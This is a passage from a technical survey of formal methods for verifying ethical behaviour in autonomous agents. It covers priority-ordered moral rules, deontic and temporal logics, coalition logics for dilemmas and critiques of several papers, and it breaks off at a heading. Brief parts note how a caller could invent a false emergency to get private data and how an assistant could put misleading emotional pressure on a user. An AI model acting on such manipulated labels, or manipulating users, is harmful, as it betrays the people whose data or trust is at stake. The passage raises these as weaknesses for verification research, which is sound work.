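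In the 2017 article, the order applies to moral values such as caution and urgency, and each moral rule takes the rank of the value it is based on. Bonnet and colleagues assume that rules based on the same value don't conflict, but say they still need to confirm this. They show the formulas only for two rules. With more rules, the general formulas become very long, but they become much shorter once the designer fills in the actual contexts and values.

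### An excuse for refusing a date

In the main worked example, three agents try to arrange a meeting. A proposes a date, and C refuses it and has to give A and B a reason. C has one moral rule against hurting anybody and another against lying, and the rule against hurting comes first. Of the four possible reasons, the first and third would hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B.

| C's true reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
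|---|---|---|
| r1: C has a date with A's wife | r2 or r4 | r1 |
| r2: C is ill | r2 | r2 |
| r3: A is bad at organising meetings | r2 or r4 | r3 |
| r4: C had an accident in the car B lent | r4 | r1, r2 or r3 |

Mermet and Simon work out the column for A, and the column for B follows from the same formulas. Both moral rules apply in every state, so the second property is vacuous. The first property restricts what C tells A to r2 or r4. The third requires C to tell A the true reason if it is one of those two. Without the third property, C could be ill and still give A the car as the reason.

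In the bottom right cell, the properties allow a lie that could hurt A. If C has damaged B's car, C may tell B that C has a date with A's wife, because r1 isn't on the list of reasons that hurt B. The lie would hurt A if B repeated it. A designer might add that A and B must hear the same reason. Only r2 hurts neither of them, so C would then always claim to be ill. The method can't express this addition, because each rule can restrict only one variable at a time. Mermet and Simon acknowledge this restriction and leave linked variables to future work. Their example of linked variables is a speed limit on ice that falls as the car turns more sharply.

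A simpler example from the same article has a fault in the moral rules themselves. An agent controls the traffic light on road 1, where it crosses road 2. The rule of caution requires light 1 to be orange or red whenever light 2 is green or orange. The other rule requires light 1 to be green at all times, because road 1 is a priority road. With caution first, and with AG added here, the properties are:

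- AG(light2 ∈ {green, orange} → light1 ∈ {orange, red})
- AG(light2 = red → light1 = green)

Together they imply that light 1 can be orange only while light 2 is green or orange. Cars that cross on orange may therefore meet traffic with a green light, and the two lights are never both red. The crossing would be dangerous even if a prover confirmed that the agent follows the ethical rule.

### Theorem proving instead of model checking

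Mermet and Simon verify agents with their own method, GDT4MAS, in which the designer describes an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals. In one example, the goal is to light a room. The agent first tries entering, which should make a photoelectric cell turn on the light, and uses the switch if that fails. For each goal, the designer states what is true if it succeeds and what is still true if it fails. The method then generates logical formulas from the tree. If a theorem prover can prove them all, the agent's behaviour preserves its invariants.

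They give two reasons for preferring this to model checking. First, the number of possible runs explodes in a complex multi-agent system. GDT4MAS divides the proof into small independent parts, so a prover could establish the properties of C's answers by examining only the steps that change C's reason or answer, however many other agents there are. Second, model checkers for agents mostly handle propositional formulas, which combine a fixed stock of yes-or-no statements. GDT4MAS uses first-order logic, which can express claims about all numbers or all agents.

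The first reason is weaker for finite models with a regular structure, since MCMAS checked the rescue teams' 7 × 10³⁸ states in under ten seconds. The second still holds for models whose variables have unlimited ranges. Neither matters for the meeting example, which a model checker could handle easily.

Theorem proving can also be inconclusive, because first-order logic is only semi-decidable. A prover can eventually find a proof of any valid formula but may search forever if the formula isn't valid. Boissier and colleagues point out that a failed attempt doesn't reveal whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover has missed the proof. If the agent broke the rule, a model checker would return a counterexample. In the meeting example, Mermet and Simon list the properties but don't write a goal tree for C or prove that it satisfies them.

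### Comparing actions level by level

To build ethical checks into an AI system's training, Drechsler and Plump represent ethics as a list of properties, each with a priority and a mark that shows whether it is a hard constraint. A violation predicate for each property has the value 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. For each priority level p, the program counts the violations:

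V_p(a) = the number of properties at level p that action a violates.

To compare actions a and b, the program goes down from the highest level until it finds one where the counts differ. The action with the lower count at that level is preferred. This is called lexicographic comparison because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter that differs.

| Situation | Action | Property violated | Result |
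|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker asks where somebody is | Tell the truth | Protection of life (100) | Rejected |
| | Give false information | Truthfulness (50) | Preferred |
| Confidential information could prevent harm in an emergency | Keep it confidential | Avoiding serious harm (90) | Rejected |
| | Disclose it | Privacy (40) | Preferred |

The designer doesn't have to write "lying is allowed when it saves a life". The property about truthfulness doesn't mention life, and the exception follows from comparing the two actions. The program still records the lie as a violation, so its explanation shows that there was a conflict and which level settled it. An institution that values privacy more can change one number without looking for exceptions elsewhere. With Mermet and Simon's method, the designer doesn't write exceptions either, but the method's output contains them. In the traffic example,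 the method changes the rule "light 1 is always green" to "light 1 is green if light 2 is red".

Hard constraints take precedence over all priority levels. The program rejects an action that violates one if any alternative violates none, and it reports when no such alternative exists. In the demonstration program, only non-discrimination is a hard constraint, and it has priority 80. Drechsler and Plump illustrate it with a choice between discriminating and causing a minor inconvenience, but the priority alone would decide that case. Making non-discrimination a hard constraint changes the choice between a discriminatory action and a non-discriminatory one only if the discriminatory action does better on protecting life or avoiding serious harm. For example, the program would choose an action that endangers somebody's life over one that discriminates, even though protection of life has the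 highest priority number.

### Ties

If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that the ethical model is underdetermined. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". After the program reports a tie, a higher layer of the system can ask a person, add properties or choose by a non-ethical criterion. During training, developers can also use ties to find where the list of properties needs more work.

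In their report, Boissier and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice for which an ethical principle doesn't determine the best option. By that definition, a tie is a dilemma for this program, but the attacker's question isn't. Some ties look easy to settle. For example, the life property is either true or false of an action, so endangering one person and endangering a hundred each count as one violation. If the actions are otherwise equal, the program reports a tie, whereas the first trolley rule above compares the numbers of people.

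A designer could require a chooser of this kind to satisfy two CTL formulas, which are illustrations and not from the paper:

- AG ¬dominated_action_taken
- AG(tie → AF person_consulted)

An action is dominated if the program prefers another available action to it, and "tie" means that at least two actions share the best counts. The first formula can always be satisfied because preferences based on counts can't be circular, so any finite list of actions contains at least one that isn't dominated. In a tie, the formula allows any of the best actions. The second formula is stricter than Drechsler and Plump's proposal, which doesn't always require a person. Because AF would let the system act before consulting a person, a designer may prefer AG(tie → A[¬action_taken U person_consulted]).

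### Requirements over time

Many duties concern a sequence of actions, so Drechsler and Plump outline a temporal layer based on Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard for describing how hardware should behave. They add a priority to each PSL formula, because temporal logic alone doesn't settle conflicts. Their paper gives two temporal requirements:

- AUTH: always (dangerous_action → authorized)
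- EMERGENCY: always (life_threat_detected → next_a[1..2](assistance))

In CTL, the first rule is AG(dangerous_action → authorized). A separate part of the system must ensure that "authorized" becomes true only after a person has given valid permission. It should also reset "authorized" to false afterwards, or one permission will cover every later dangerous action.

Drechsler and Plump introduce the second as a response within a limited number of steps. According to the *Property Specification Language Reference Manual*, however, next_a requires its condition in every cycle of the window, while next_e requires it in at least one. The two versions translate into CTL as follows:

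- next_a: AG(life_threat_detected → AX(assistance ∧ AX assistance))
- next_e: AG(life_threat_detected → AX(assistance ∨ AX assistance))

An agent that finished assisting in the first step would violate the requirement as printed. The next_e version seems closer to the intention, though Drechsler and Plump say the exact encoding depends on the variety of PSL. Both operators are also weak, so they don't require the later cycles to exist. A log that ends when the agent detects the threat therefore satisfies either version.

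The program can compare whole traces the same way it compares single actions, using a monitor for each property to decide whether a trace violates it. In one of the paper's two example traces, a secret is kept but no help is given. In the other, as little as possible is disclosed and help is given in time. The program ranks the second trace higher because the emergency property has priority 100 and privacy has 40. This works for requirements with a deadline, but a monitor could never count a violation of a plain AF requirement, because no finite trace can refute one.

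### Objections to the order and the labels

Neither method can show that its order is right. Bonnet and colleagues take the order as an input and say that constructing it is outside the scope of their article. Drechsler and Plump reply that formalization can expose moral disagreement but can't settle it. Two institutions may use the same program with different priorities, and anyone can compare their lists to see where they differ. Although a readable order can still be a bad one, being able to inspect it is an advantage over having values hidden in training data.

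As in the aircraft's ranking, one violation at a high level outweighs any number at lower levels. On Drechsler and Plump's list, an action that violates autonomy, truthfulness and privacy is preferred to one that violates only the rule against serious harm. The priorities don't measure how much worse a violation is, so a rule with priority 100 isn't twice as important as one with priority 50. Drechsler and Plump accept that a total order may be too rigid, and suggest partial orders, thresholds or priorities that depend on context. Mermet and Simon's ethical rules already allow the order to change with the circumstances, but in any given circumstances the order is just as strict. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) uses weights, which can let several lesser concerns add up.

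*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends a strict order of priority, which many ethical theories share, but concedes that it is much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. Its example is a robot that must refuse to fetch a coffee by car if this would break the rule "don't kill". Every car journey carries some risk of killing somebody, so without a threshold the robot could never drive. Drechsler and Plump's life property sets a threshold by covering only "substantial danger", but a slight difference in risk can then decide whether a danger outweighs everything lower on the list or doesn't count at all.

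The labels may also misdescribe the situation. In Drechsler and Plump's example, an assistant puts misleading emotional pressure on a user, and the program rejects this only if another component has labelled it as manipulation. They reply that the guarantee depends on the labels, as a proof about a chip depends on the model of the chip. A strict order makes such errors more serious, because one wrong label at a high level can reverse the decision. For instance, a caller who invents an emergency could obtain private information, since the false label "serious harm" at 90 would outweigh the correct label "privacy" at 40. Drechsler and Plump propose security rules under which only authenticated teachers may change priorities and untrusted input can't alter the specification. Those rules protect the list of properties, but they wouldn't stop a caller from inventing an emergency.

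Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify arbitrary internal workings of large language models with current techniques. They suggest specifying the parts around the model, such as its tool calls and memory operations. These parts are easier to label correctly, because a log can show whether an agent called a tool without permission, but not whether it manipulated somebody.

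## An aircraft at take-off: actions labelled obligatory, permitted or forbidden

Drechsler and Plump's program keeps every action available and compares the actions' violations when a conflict arises. A designer can instead label each action in advance and delete the forbidden ones from the model, so that a checker checks only acceptable behaviour. Ghosh and Smith (2025) do this in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* for an uncrewed aircraft that must taxi past obstacles and take off. Their labels come from deontic logic, the study of obligation, permission and prohibition.

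Ghosh and Smith define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which two moral principles conflict. Their example is a person who can provide for a family only by writing malicious software. In the take-off model, avoiding obstacles breaks no other principle, so the model tests the labelling method but not how to resolve a dilemma.

### Deleting the forbidden moves

The engineer labels each state in the model with an obligatory, a permissible and a forbidden action. For example, the aircraft must move forward into take-off mode if it meets no obstacle, it may move forward, and it must not turn right at a distance of 100 feet if it meets obstacle 1. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) instead computes obligations by weighing how desirable and how likely each action's outcomes are.

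The algorithm then builds the graph:

1. It draws arrows between the states and classifies each arrow as admissible or inadmissible.
2. It deletes the inadmissible arrows.
3. Wherever it has deleted an arrow, it gives the state at the start of that arrow a loop to itself, so that the state still has a successor.

Ghosh and Smith define an arrow as inadmissible if the state it leaves has a real forbidden action in its triple. Other states have a placeholder there, which doesn't restrict movement. The aircraft can therefore reach an obstacle but never leave it. Ghosh and Smith explain that meeting an obstacle ends the aircraft's motion, and that the loop represents preventing the forbidden action.

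In the paper's prose description, the algorithm starts with an arrow from each state to every other state. Taken literally, this would let a stopped aircraft take off in a single step. The layout of the airport must therefore come from the list of outcomes the engineer gives the algorithm.

Ghosh and Smith adapted the scenario from the aircraft that Dennis and colleagues verified. The aircraft can stop, move forward or turn, and the model records its distance from the start in steps of 50, up to 250. On one successful route, it moves forward to 50, turns right, continues to 150 and takes off.

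### What the six queries establish

Ghosh and Smith put six queries to NuSMV, given here in simplified notation.

| Query | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | EF take_off | Can the aircraft take off? |
| Q2 | EG(forward ∨ stop ∨ turn ∨ take_off) | Is there a path on which it only ever makes these movements? |
| Q3 | EF stop | Can it be stopped at some point? |
| Q4 | EF distance_150 | Can it reach a distance of 150? |
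| Q5 | AG ¬distance_250 | Does it stay clear of a distance of 250 on every path? |
| Q6 | EF obstacle_2 | Can it meet obstacle 2? |

Five of the six use the existential operators EF or EG, and only Q5 uses AG. If Q1 is true, the graph contains at least one route to take-off, so a plan exists. An engineer can find such a plan by testing AG ¬take_off and reading the counterexample. This fits Ghosh and Smith's aim of giving the user an ethically admissible plan.

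Even if the answer to Q1 is true, the aircraft may not follow the plan. The same graph may contain a path on which the aircraft drives up to an obstacle and stays there for ever. AF take_off would guarantee a take-off, but it is false if the aircraft can reach such an obstacle before taking off, because the algorithm has put a loop there. To get the guarantee, the engineer would need to check the graph together with the program that chooses the aircraft's moves.

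Some of the queries are weak tests of the aircraft's conduct. Q3 is true immediately, since the aircraft starts in a stopped state. Q2 lists every movement in the example Ghosh and Smith draw, so it is true there whatever the aircraft does. "False" would be the more useful answer to Q6, because it would mean that no path leads to obstacle 2.

None of the queries tests an obligation. The duty to move forward could be written as AG(no_obstacle → AX(forward ∨ take_off)). The successful route above would break this rule, because the aircraft turns right at 50 with no obstacle present. The model still allows the turn because the algorithm deletes arrows only for forbidden actions. Ghosh and Smith say that their method needs information only about forbidden actions, so the "obligatory" label doesn't constrain the aircraft.

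### From one aircraft to several

Ghosh and Smith conclude from their running times that the method is scalable. Between 3 and 40 obstacles, the time for Q1 rose by 25%, from 59.63 to 74.39 milliseconds, and the time for Q5 by 13%, from 102.28 to 115.74. Q1 was slightly faster with five obstacles than with three, so much of the time may be fixed overhead from running the tool. The results table lists the times without the answers, although Ghosh and Smith note that Q5 should sometimes be false, depending on the size of the model.

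We can infer little about systems with many agents from these figures. For each new obstacle, Ghosh and Smith inserted another stretch just before the end of the route, so the corridor grew by roughly the same amount each time. A second aircraft would instead multiply the number of joint states, as extra agents did in the rescue teams' model.

Another aircraft moves and makes decisions, unlike a fixed obstacle, so whether a right turn is forbidden could change from one step to the next. A route to take-off might exist only if the other aircraft gives way, and EF take_off would be true even if that aircraft never gave way.

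*Formal Raising* says that Ghosh and Smith's approach considers changes of context and multi-agent settings. However, their 2025 paper models only one aircraft and leaves a framework for several vehicles landing and taking off to future work.

### The cost of deletion

After the algorithm has deleted every violation from the model, no formula can usefully state what must follow one, because AG(violation → AX report) and AG(violation → AX ¬report) are both vacuously true. A real aircraft might still hit a service vehicle, and its operator would then need a rule about stopping the engine or alerting the tower.

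Dilemmas make this more serious, because they can force a violation. If every action available in a state is forbidden, the algorithm deletes all the arrows to other states and leaves only the loop, so the agent in the model stays in that state for ever. This is realistic for an aircraft that has stopped on the ground, but not for the drone above the stadium, which cannot keep hovering once its battery fails.

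### Why standard deontic logic rejects dilemmas

Deontic logic can describe duties that agents break. Op means that p is obligatory, O¬p means that p is forbidden, and Pp means that p is permitted. Pp is short for ¬O¬p, so p is permitted when it is not forbidden. In the usual semantics, Op is true if p is true in every ideal world. A world is a complete way things could be, and an ideal world is one in which all the duties that apply are met.

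Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, point out that Op doesn't generally imply p. A drone might stay in the air even though it has a duty to land. But AG p always implies p.

*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) describes standard deontic logic as the modal logic K with a seriality axiom. In K, Oq follows from Op and O(p → q). Seriality means that every world has at least one ideal alternative. The axiom is Op → Pp, so whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

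The standard form of a dilemma is Op ∧ O¬p. Two duties Oa and Ob that cannot both be met reduce to this form. If a rules out b in every ideal world, then Oa implies O¬b, which conflicts with Ob. The contradiction follows in two steps:

1. By seriality, Op implies Pp, which is short for ¬O¬p.
2. The dilemma also asserts O¬p.

Both p and ¬p would have to be true in some ideal world, which is impossible. Similarly, the small drone's AX duties were inconsistent because no next state could satisfy them all.

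*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) applies the logic to two surgery robots. One ethical code requires the first robot to make sure that life support is terminated. Another requires it to make sure that life support is not terminated, and requires the second robot to make sure that pain medication isn't delayed. To test whether a code guarantees the best outcome, the method combines the code with the denial of that outcome and uses a prover to check whether the combination is unsatisfiable. If a hospital adopted both codes, they would be unsatisfiable even without the denial, so they would pass the test for the best outcome and also for the worst.

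Dropping the seriality axiom removes the contradiction but leaves another problem, called deontic explosion. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so Op and O¬p together imply Oq for any q. For example, a drone obliged both to land and not to land would also be obliged to crash into the crowd.

*Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's* (Vaz and Coniglio, 2025) studies logics that avoid this, following a 1986 proposal by da Costa and Carnielli. These logics have a weaker negation, under which p and ¬p can both be true without implying every other statement. Conflicting duties can then coexist, but only because p and its weak negation can both be true in an ideal world. A drone cannot both land and not land, so such a logic can describe the dilemma but does not give the drone an action it can take.

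### Keeping violations in the model

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies because an agent has broken another duty. Dixon and McCabe-Dansted present RoCTL, an extension of CTL that can express some of these obligations, in *Resolution for a Temporal Logic of Robustness (Extended Version)*. Its models have success arrows and failure arrows, and every state has at least one success arrow. The operators differ in which paths they cover.

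| Operator | Paths on which the statement must be true |
|---|---|
| A | All paths, with or without failures |
| O ("obligatory") | All paths without failures |
| Robustly | The present path, and every path that leaves it by one step of either type and then has no failures |

Dixon and McCabe-Dansted's example is a heartbeat link, which should stay connected but, if it ever becomes disconnected, should stay disconnected. With c for "connected", and G and X as in CTL, the formula is

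OG c ∧ OG AX OG(¬c → AG ¬c).

The first part means that the link is always connected on every path without failures. Adding OG(¬c → AG ¬c) for the second duty would be vacuous, because O covers only paths without failures and the link never disconnects on these. The addition would be just as vacuous if the designer had deleted the failures. The AX solves this by allowing the next step from any point on a failure-free path to be a failure. The inner OG then covers what should happen afterwards.

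Two states are enough to satisfy the formula. The state "up" has a success arrow to itself and a failure arrow to "down", and "down" has only a success arrow to itself. Adding an arrow from "down" back to "up", even a failure arrow, makes the formula false because the final AG covers all paths. The formula makes reconnection impossible, which is stronger than saying that the link should stay disconnected.

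The "robustly" operator is useful when agents depend on each other. In another of the paper's examples, two generals coordinate an attack using messages that may get lost. The first general sends plans until a reply arrives and then commits. The second receives the plans, sends two replies and then commits. The requirement is O Robustly F(both_committed), meaning that both generals eventually commit even if one message is lost. The second reply protects against the loss of the first, but if both are lost, the second general attacks alone.

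#### Duties in CTL

RoCTL without "robustly" and its dual, "prone", can be translated into CTL. The translation adds a label, viol, which is true in states entered by a failure arrow. For example, OX p becomes AX(viol ∨ p), meaning that every next state either results from a failure or satisfies p. Dixon and McCabe-Dansted use the translation to test whether requirements are consistent, but a designer could put the same label in a model for NuSMV. The designer would have to split in two any state that both failure and non-failure arrows lead to, and could then write AG(viol → AX reported), which would not be vacuous if failures were reachable.

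The translation also adds AG EX ¬viol, because every state in RoCTL has a success arrow. This rules out dilemmas in which every action is a violation, much as seriality does in standard deontic logic. RoCTL can therefore describe what should follow an avoidable failure, such as a lost connection, but not an unavoidable one. A designer could count the least bad action as a success, but the designer would then be resolving the dilemma in advance.

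The designer could also drop the condition, but AX viol would then be true in the dilemma, and so AX(viol ∨ p) would be true for every p. Everything would be obligatory in the next step, so deontic explosion would return.

It is probably simpler to keep the viol label, drop the O operator and write the requirements directly in CTL. For example, EF AX viol holds if the system can reach a state where every next step is a violation. In such a state, AG(AX viol → AX(lesser_harm ∧ reported)) requires the agent to choose the lesser harm and report it.

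### Duty and time in records of decisions

Priya and Rao combine the deontic operators with linear-time operators and apply them to recorded decisions instead of a model's possible paths. One dataset comes from COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the other from a system that predicts loan decisions. They wrote five properties for each system and tested them with Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas. COMPAS failed three of the five and the loan system failed two. Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, but say their results concern example datasets and aren't claims about deployed systems.

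One property that COMPAS failed should forbid labelling people as likely to reoffend because of a sensitive attribute. For each person, the formula is

¬P(η → σ),

where η means that the person is African-American and σ that the system labels the person as likely to reoffend. But ¬P(η → σ) is equivalent to O¬(η → σ), and so to O(η ∧ ¬σ). The formula therefore requires everybody in the records to be African-American and to be free of the label. An ordinary dataset would fail this whether or not the system discriminated, so the failure is not evidence of discrimination.

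Replacing the arrow with "and" wouldn't repair the formula, because ¬P(η ∧ σ) would forbid the system to label any African-American defendant, whatever the reason. The ban concerns why the system makes a decision, so testing it requires comparing cases. Priya and Rao define counterfactual fairness as decisions staying the same when the sensitive attribute changes, but a record of one decision per person doesn't include the decision that person would have received with a different attribute.

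Priya and Rao's formula for equal treatment in the loan data does compare applicants, and it requires the same decision for any two with similar credit scores and incomes. The data failed this test, so at least one similar pair received different decisions. Priya and Rao interpret the failure as a disparity between men and women, but this formula doesn't include gender.

Both systems passed the test about appeals. For COMPAS, the test requires that whenever the system labels somebody as likely to reoffend, that person will eventually be permitted to appeal. In CTL, this would be AG(labelled → AF appeal_permitted). The loan program, however, defines the statement about appeals as true of exactly the applicants the system rejected, so the result doesn't depend on whether anybody could really appeal. The listings also give each person the same attributes and decisions at every moment, so the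 data cannot show a system becoming less fair over time. Priya and Rao leave resolving ethical dilemmas to future work.

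## Two cars and an unavoidable victim: dilemmas as choices

In an invented example, two cars meet on a road too narrow for both, and neither can stop in time. They can avoid a crash only by using a lay-by. The CTL model has three states. "Approach" has an arrow to "safe" and an arrow to "crash", and each of those has a loop. AF safe is false at "approach", and EF safe is true. Like the carriage graph in the first section, this graph doesn't show who causes what, so no CTL formula about it can express whether either driver could have prevented the crash.

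The answer depends on where the lay-by is.

| Lay-by | When the cars are safe | Who can ensure safety |
|---|---|---|
| On car a's side | a pulls in, whatever b does | a alone |
| On car b's side | b pulls in, whatever a does | b alone |
| In the middle, with room for one car | Exactly one of them pulls in | Only a and b together |

All three roads have the same graph, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas. With the lay-by on car a's side, AF safe is false even though car a can ensure safety. If the cars crash on that road, only car a could have prevented it.

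### What a coalition can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds the missing information by replacing the Kripke structure with a game, in which the agents' joint moves determine the next state (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*). A strategy tells an agent which move to make in each situation. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p means that the agents in the coalition C have strategies that together ensure that p holds at some point, whatever the other agents do. Similarly, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p means that they can ensure that p always holds, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p means that they can ensure that p holds in the next state.

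CTL's path quantifiers are the two extreme cases. If C is empty, every path remains possible, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F p is the same as AF p. If C contains all the agents, their strategies fix a single path, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is the same as EF p. With the lay-by on car a's side, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F safe is true and ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F safe is false.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose processors share memory. Engineers had required that no processor ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell, and wrote this as AG(EF read ∧ EF write). That formula is true even if processor a can read only when all the others cooperate. The formula AG(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write) guarantees that a can get access whatever the others do. The same change fixes the off-switch requirement from the first section, since AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off requires that the operator can always turn the machine off without its cooperation.

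The resolution rule for the small drone shows what ATL adds for dilemmas. Suppose the drone in the original five-state model chooses whether to ask or act alone, and the person chooses whether to answer. The formulas below are illustrations.

| Formula | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AG(dilemma → AF resolved) | False | The person may never answer |
| AG(dilemma → ⟨⟨drone⟩⟩F resolved) | False | Once the drone has asked, it can only wait |
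| AG(dilemma → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F resolved) | True | The person can answer if asked, and otherwise the drone acts |
| AG(dilemma → ⟨⟨person⟩⟩F lesser_harm) | False | The drone may act alone and do the greater harm |
| AG(dilemma → ⟨⟨drone, person⟩⟩F lesser_harm) | True | The drone can ask and the person can answer |

The CTL version shows only that a dilemma may go unresolved. The ATL versions show that the person can always prevent this, but that avoiding the greater harm takes both of them. However, the ATL versions describe abilities, and a person who can answer may not. A designer who needs a guarantee still needs AF, and therefore the timeout.

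Showing that no single agent can cause a harm is not enough to rule it out. On the road with one small lay-by in the middle, neither car can force a crash, because the other may make the choice that avoids it, but a crash can still happen. Alur and colleagues note that "no component can violate the requirement on its own" is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to always meet the requirement.

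### A forced choice between statements

An agent may be able to prevent either of two harms but not both. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define a dilemma as a situation that forces an agent to choose consciously which of several statements will be true. In their first example, the agent has two actions, L, which kills Alice, and R, which kills Bob. In their second, the agent also has a neutral action, N, after which one of them dies at random. Naumov and Yew count only the first as a dilemma, because in the second the agent can choose N and leave the outcome open.

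They write [a: p, q] for "agent a has a dilemma between p and q". Leaving aside costs, which come later, the formula is true under two conditions:

1. Each action of a forces a specific one of the statements to be true, whatever the other agents and chance do.
2. No smaller set of statements meets condition 1.

Condition 1 holds in the first example because L forces Alice's death and R forces Bob's. It fails in the second because N forces neither death. Condition 2 excludes irrelevant alternatives from the list.

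Both examples have the same CTL graph, with one arrow to Alice's death and one to Bob's. A designer can still express the difference in CTL by labelling each state with the agent's last action. The following formula, which is not in the paper, is true exactly when an agent with the actions L and R has the dilemma:

(AX(did_L → alice) ∨ AX(did_L → bob)) ∧ (AX(did_R → alice) ∨ AX(did_R → bob)) ∧ ¬AX alice ∧ ¬AX bob

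If the agent also has N, the designer adds AX(did_N → alice) ∨ AX(did_N → bob). This clause is false, so the whole formula is false. An ordinary CTL checker can therefore find dilemmas of this type, but the formula needs one such clause for every action, or for every combination of actions if several agents decide together.

#### Dilemmas and blame

Naumov and Yew prove that no formula about blame can replace their operator. They use a common definition, under which an agent is to blame for p if p is true and the agent had an action that would have prevented it. If Alice dies, the agent is to blame for her death in both examples, even if it chose N and she died by chance, because R would have saved her. The agent is never to blame for "Alice or Bob is dead", because no action could have prevented that.

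The proof shows that adding N never changes who is to blame for what. N leaves both outcomes open, so it can guarantee that a statement is false only if the statement is false in both, in which case L and R guarantee it too. Every formula built from blame therefore has the same truth value in both examples, but the dilemma formula is true in only one. Naumov and Yew add that the same two examples separate their operator from the basic logic of what coalitions can force.

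The definition captures whether an agent has to choose, not whether somebody will be harmed. A manufacturer could remove every dilemma of this type by installing a random-choice button, and just as many people would die. Naumov and Yew extend the definition to agents with imperfect information. An agent that can't tell which action kills whom isn't making a conscious choice, so it has no dilemma. A rule such as "consult a person whenever there is a dilemma" would then apply less often to a car with worse sensors. A designer may prefer to trigger the rule with AX(alice ∨ bob), which is true however the choice is made.

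An action that ends the game vacuously forces every statement, as dead ends do in CTL. Naumov and Yew intend this, and conclude that an agent cannot escape a dilemma by ending the game. But if a designer models a harmless emergency stop this way, the model will contain a dilemma that the real system does not have.

### Two cars, two buses and four pedestrians

In Naumov and Yew's main example, four pedestrians are stranded on a four-lane highway, and it is too late for the self-driving cars a and b to stop. Each car can pull left, drive straight or pull right into a bus. Bus c is next to car a, and bus d is next to car b. The table shows who dies.

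| | b pulls left | b drives straight | b pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a pulls left** | The pedestrians | Passengers in a and b | Passengers in b and d |
| **a drives straight** | Passengers in a and b | The pedestrians | Passengers in b and d |
| **a pulls right** | Passengers in a and c | Passengers in a and c | Passengers in a, b, c and d |

Somebody dies in every cell, so a prohibition of the form AG ¬(a person is killed) is false whatever the cars do. Car a's dilemma is between two statements. If it pulls right, its own passengers and some in bus c will certainly die. If it does anything else, one of three things will happen, depending on car b: the pedestrians die, the two cars collide, or car b hits bus d. If the cars decide together, they have a single dilemma with four options, which are those three outcomes and a collision between car a and bus c.

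#### A limit on sacrifice

Naumov and Yew give each action a cost and each agent a limit on the cost it will accept. They normalize the costs so that every agent has at least one action with zero cost. For example, if four actions are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and an agent with a limit of zero can choose only between the two that kill five. An infinite cost can represent an action that a moral theory forbids regardless of its results.

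They apply this to a policy that a Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016, under which a self-driving car should first save the people inside it. The company later retracted the policy. The cost of an action is then the number of people in the car that the action is certain to kill, beyond the unavoidable minimum, and the limit is zero. If only car a follows the policy, it can't pull right. It may still pull left or drive straight, because its passengers then die only if car b makes a particular choice. Car a no longer has a dilemma, since both remaining actions force the same three-part statement. Car b's dilemma also changes, because car a will no longer hit bus c.

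If both cars follow the policy and decide together, they must choose between killing the pedestrians and colliding head-on when the limit applies to each car's own action. If the limit applies to their joint decision, the collision is also forbidden, and the pedestrians die. Naumov and Yew think the policy was meant for individual cars. A policy for the whole fleet could sacrifice a passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another.

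The cost counts only deaths that are certain to happen, so driving straight has a cost of zero for car a even if car b is very likely to pull left and kill everyone in both cars. The aircraft in Dennis and Fisher's work instead treats any risk of hitting a person as a full violation, so neither method takes probabilities into account.

#### What the axioms cover

Naumov and Yew also give four axioms for reasoning about dilemmas. One is that if each action forces some statement in a list X and some statement in a list Y, then each action forces a pair made of one from each list. The axioms are sound and complete for games with costs and perfect information, so they prove exactly the formulas that are true in all such games. Naumov and Yew leave a system for imperfect information to future work. They expect, but don't prove, that a computer can always decide whether a formula follows from the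 axioms if the limits are rational numbers. The language has no operators for time beyond the next step. No axiom ranks the options, so the system can't be used to determine which one the agent should take.

### Duties from the best available choices

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, derive what an agent should choose. They distinguish four statements: that a car will change lanes, sees to it that it changes lanes, can change lanes, and ought to change lanes. The first may be true because the car hits a slippery patch. They use John Horty's logic, which can express all four.

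Time branches as in CTL, and a history is one complete path. An action at a given moment is the set of histories that remain possible after it. An agent "sees to it that p" if p is true on every history in the action it takes. It does so deliberately if, in addition, p was not already inevitable. The duty then follows in three steps:

1. Every history has a value, which is a number.
2. An action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other agents do.
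3. The agent ought to see to it that p if all its optimal actions guarantee p.

In the driving example, a car follows a slower one and can either stay in its lane or overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Every history in which it stays has a higher value than any in which it overtakes, because overtaking risks a head-on collision. Staying is therefore the only optimal action, and the car ought not to overtake. If it overtakes anyway, it reaches a new moment of choice where the optimal action is to return to its lane, so it ought to do that within two steps. The designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for a car that has already broken its duty, as they would in CTL.

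However, the method can produce duties that nobody intended. If the car consumes a certain amount of energy in every history in which it stays in its lane, it has a duty to consume that much energy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this because consuming that amount is necessary for an optimal history.

#### Intel's rules for avoiding blame

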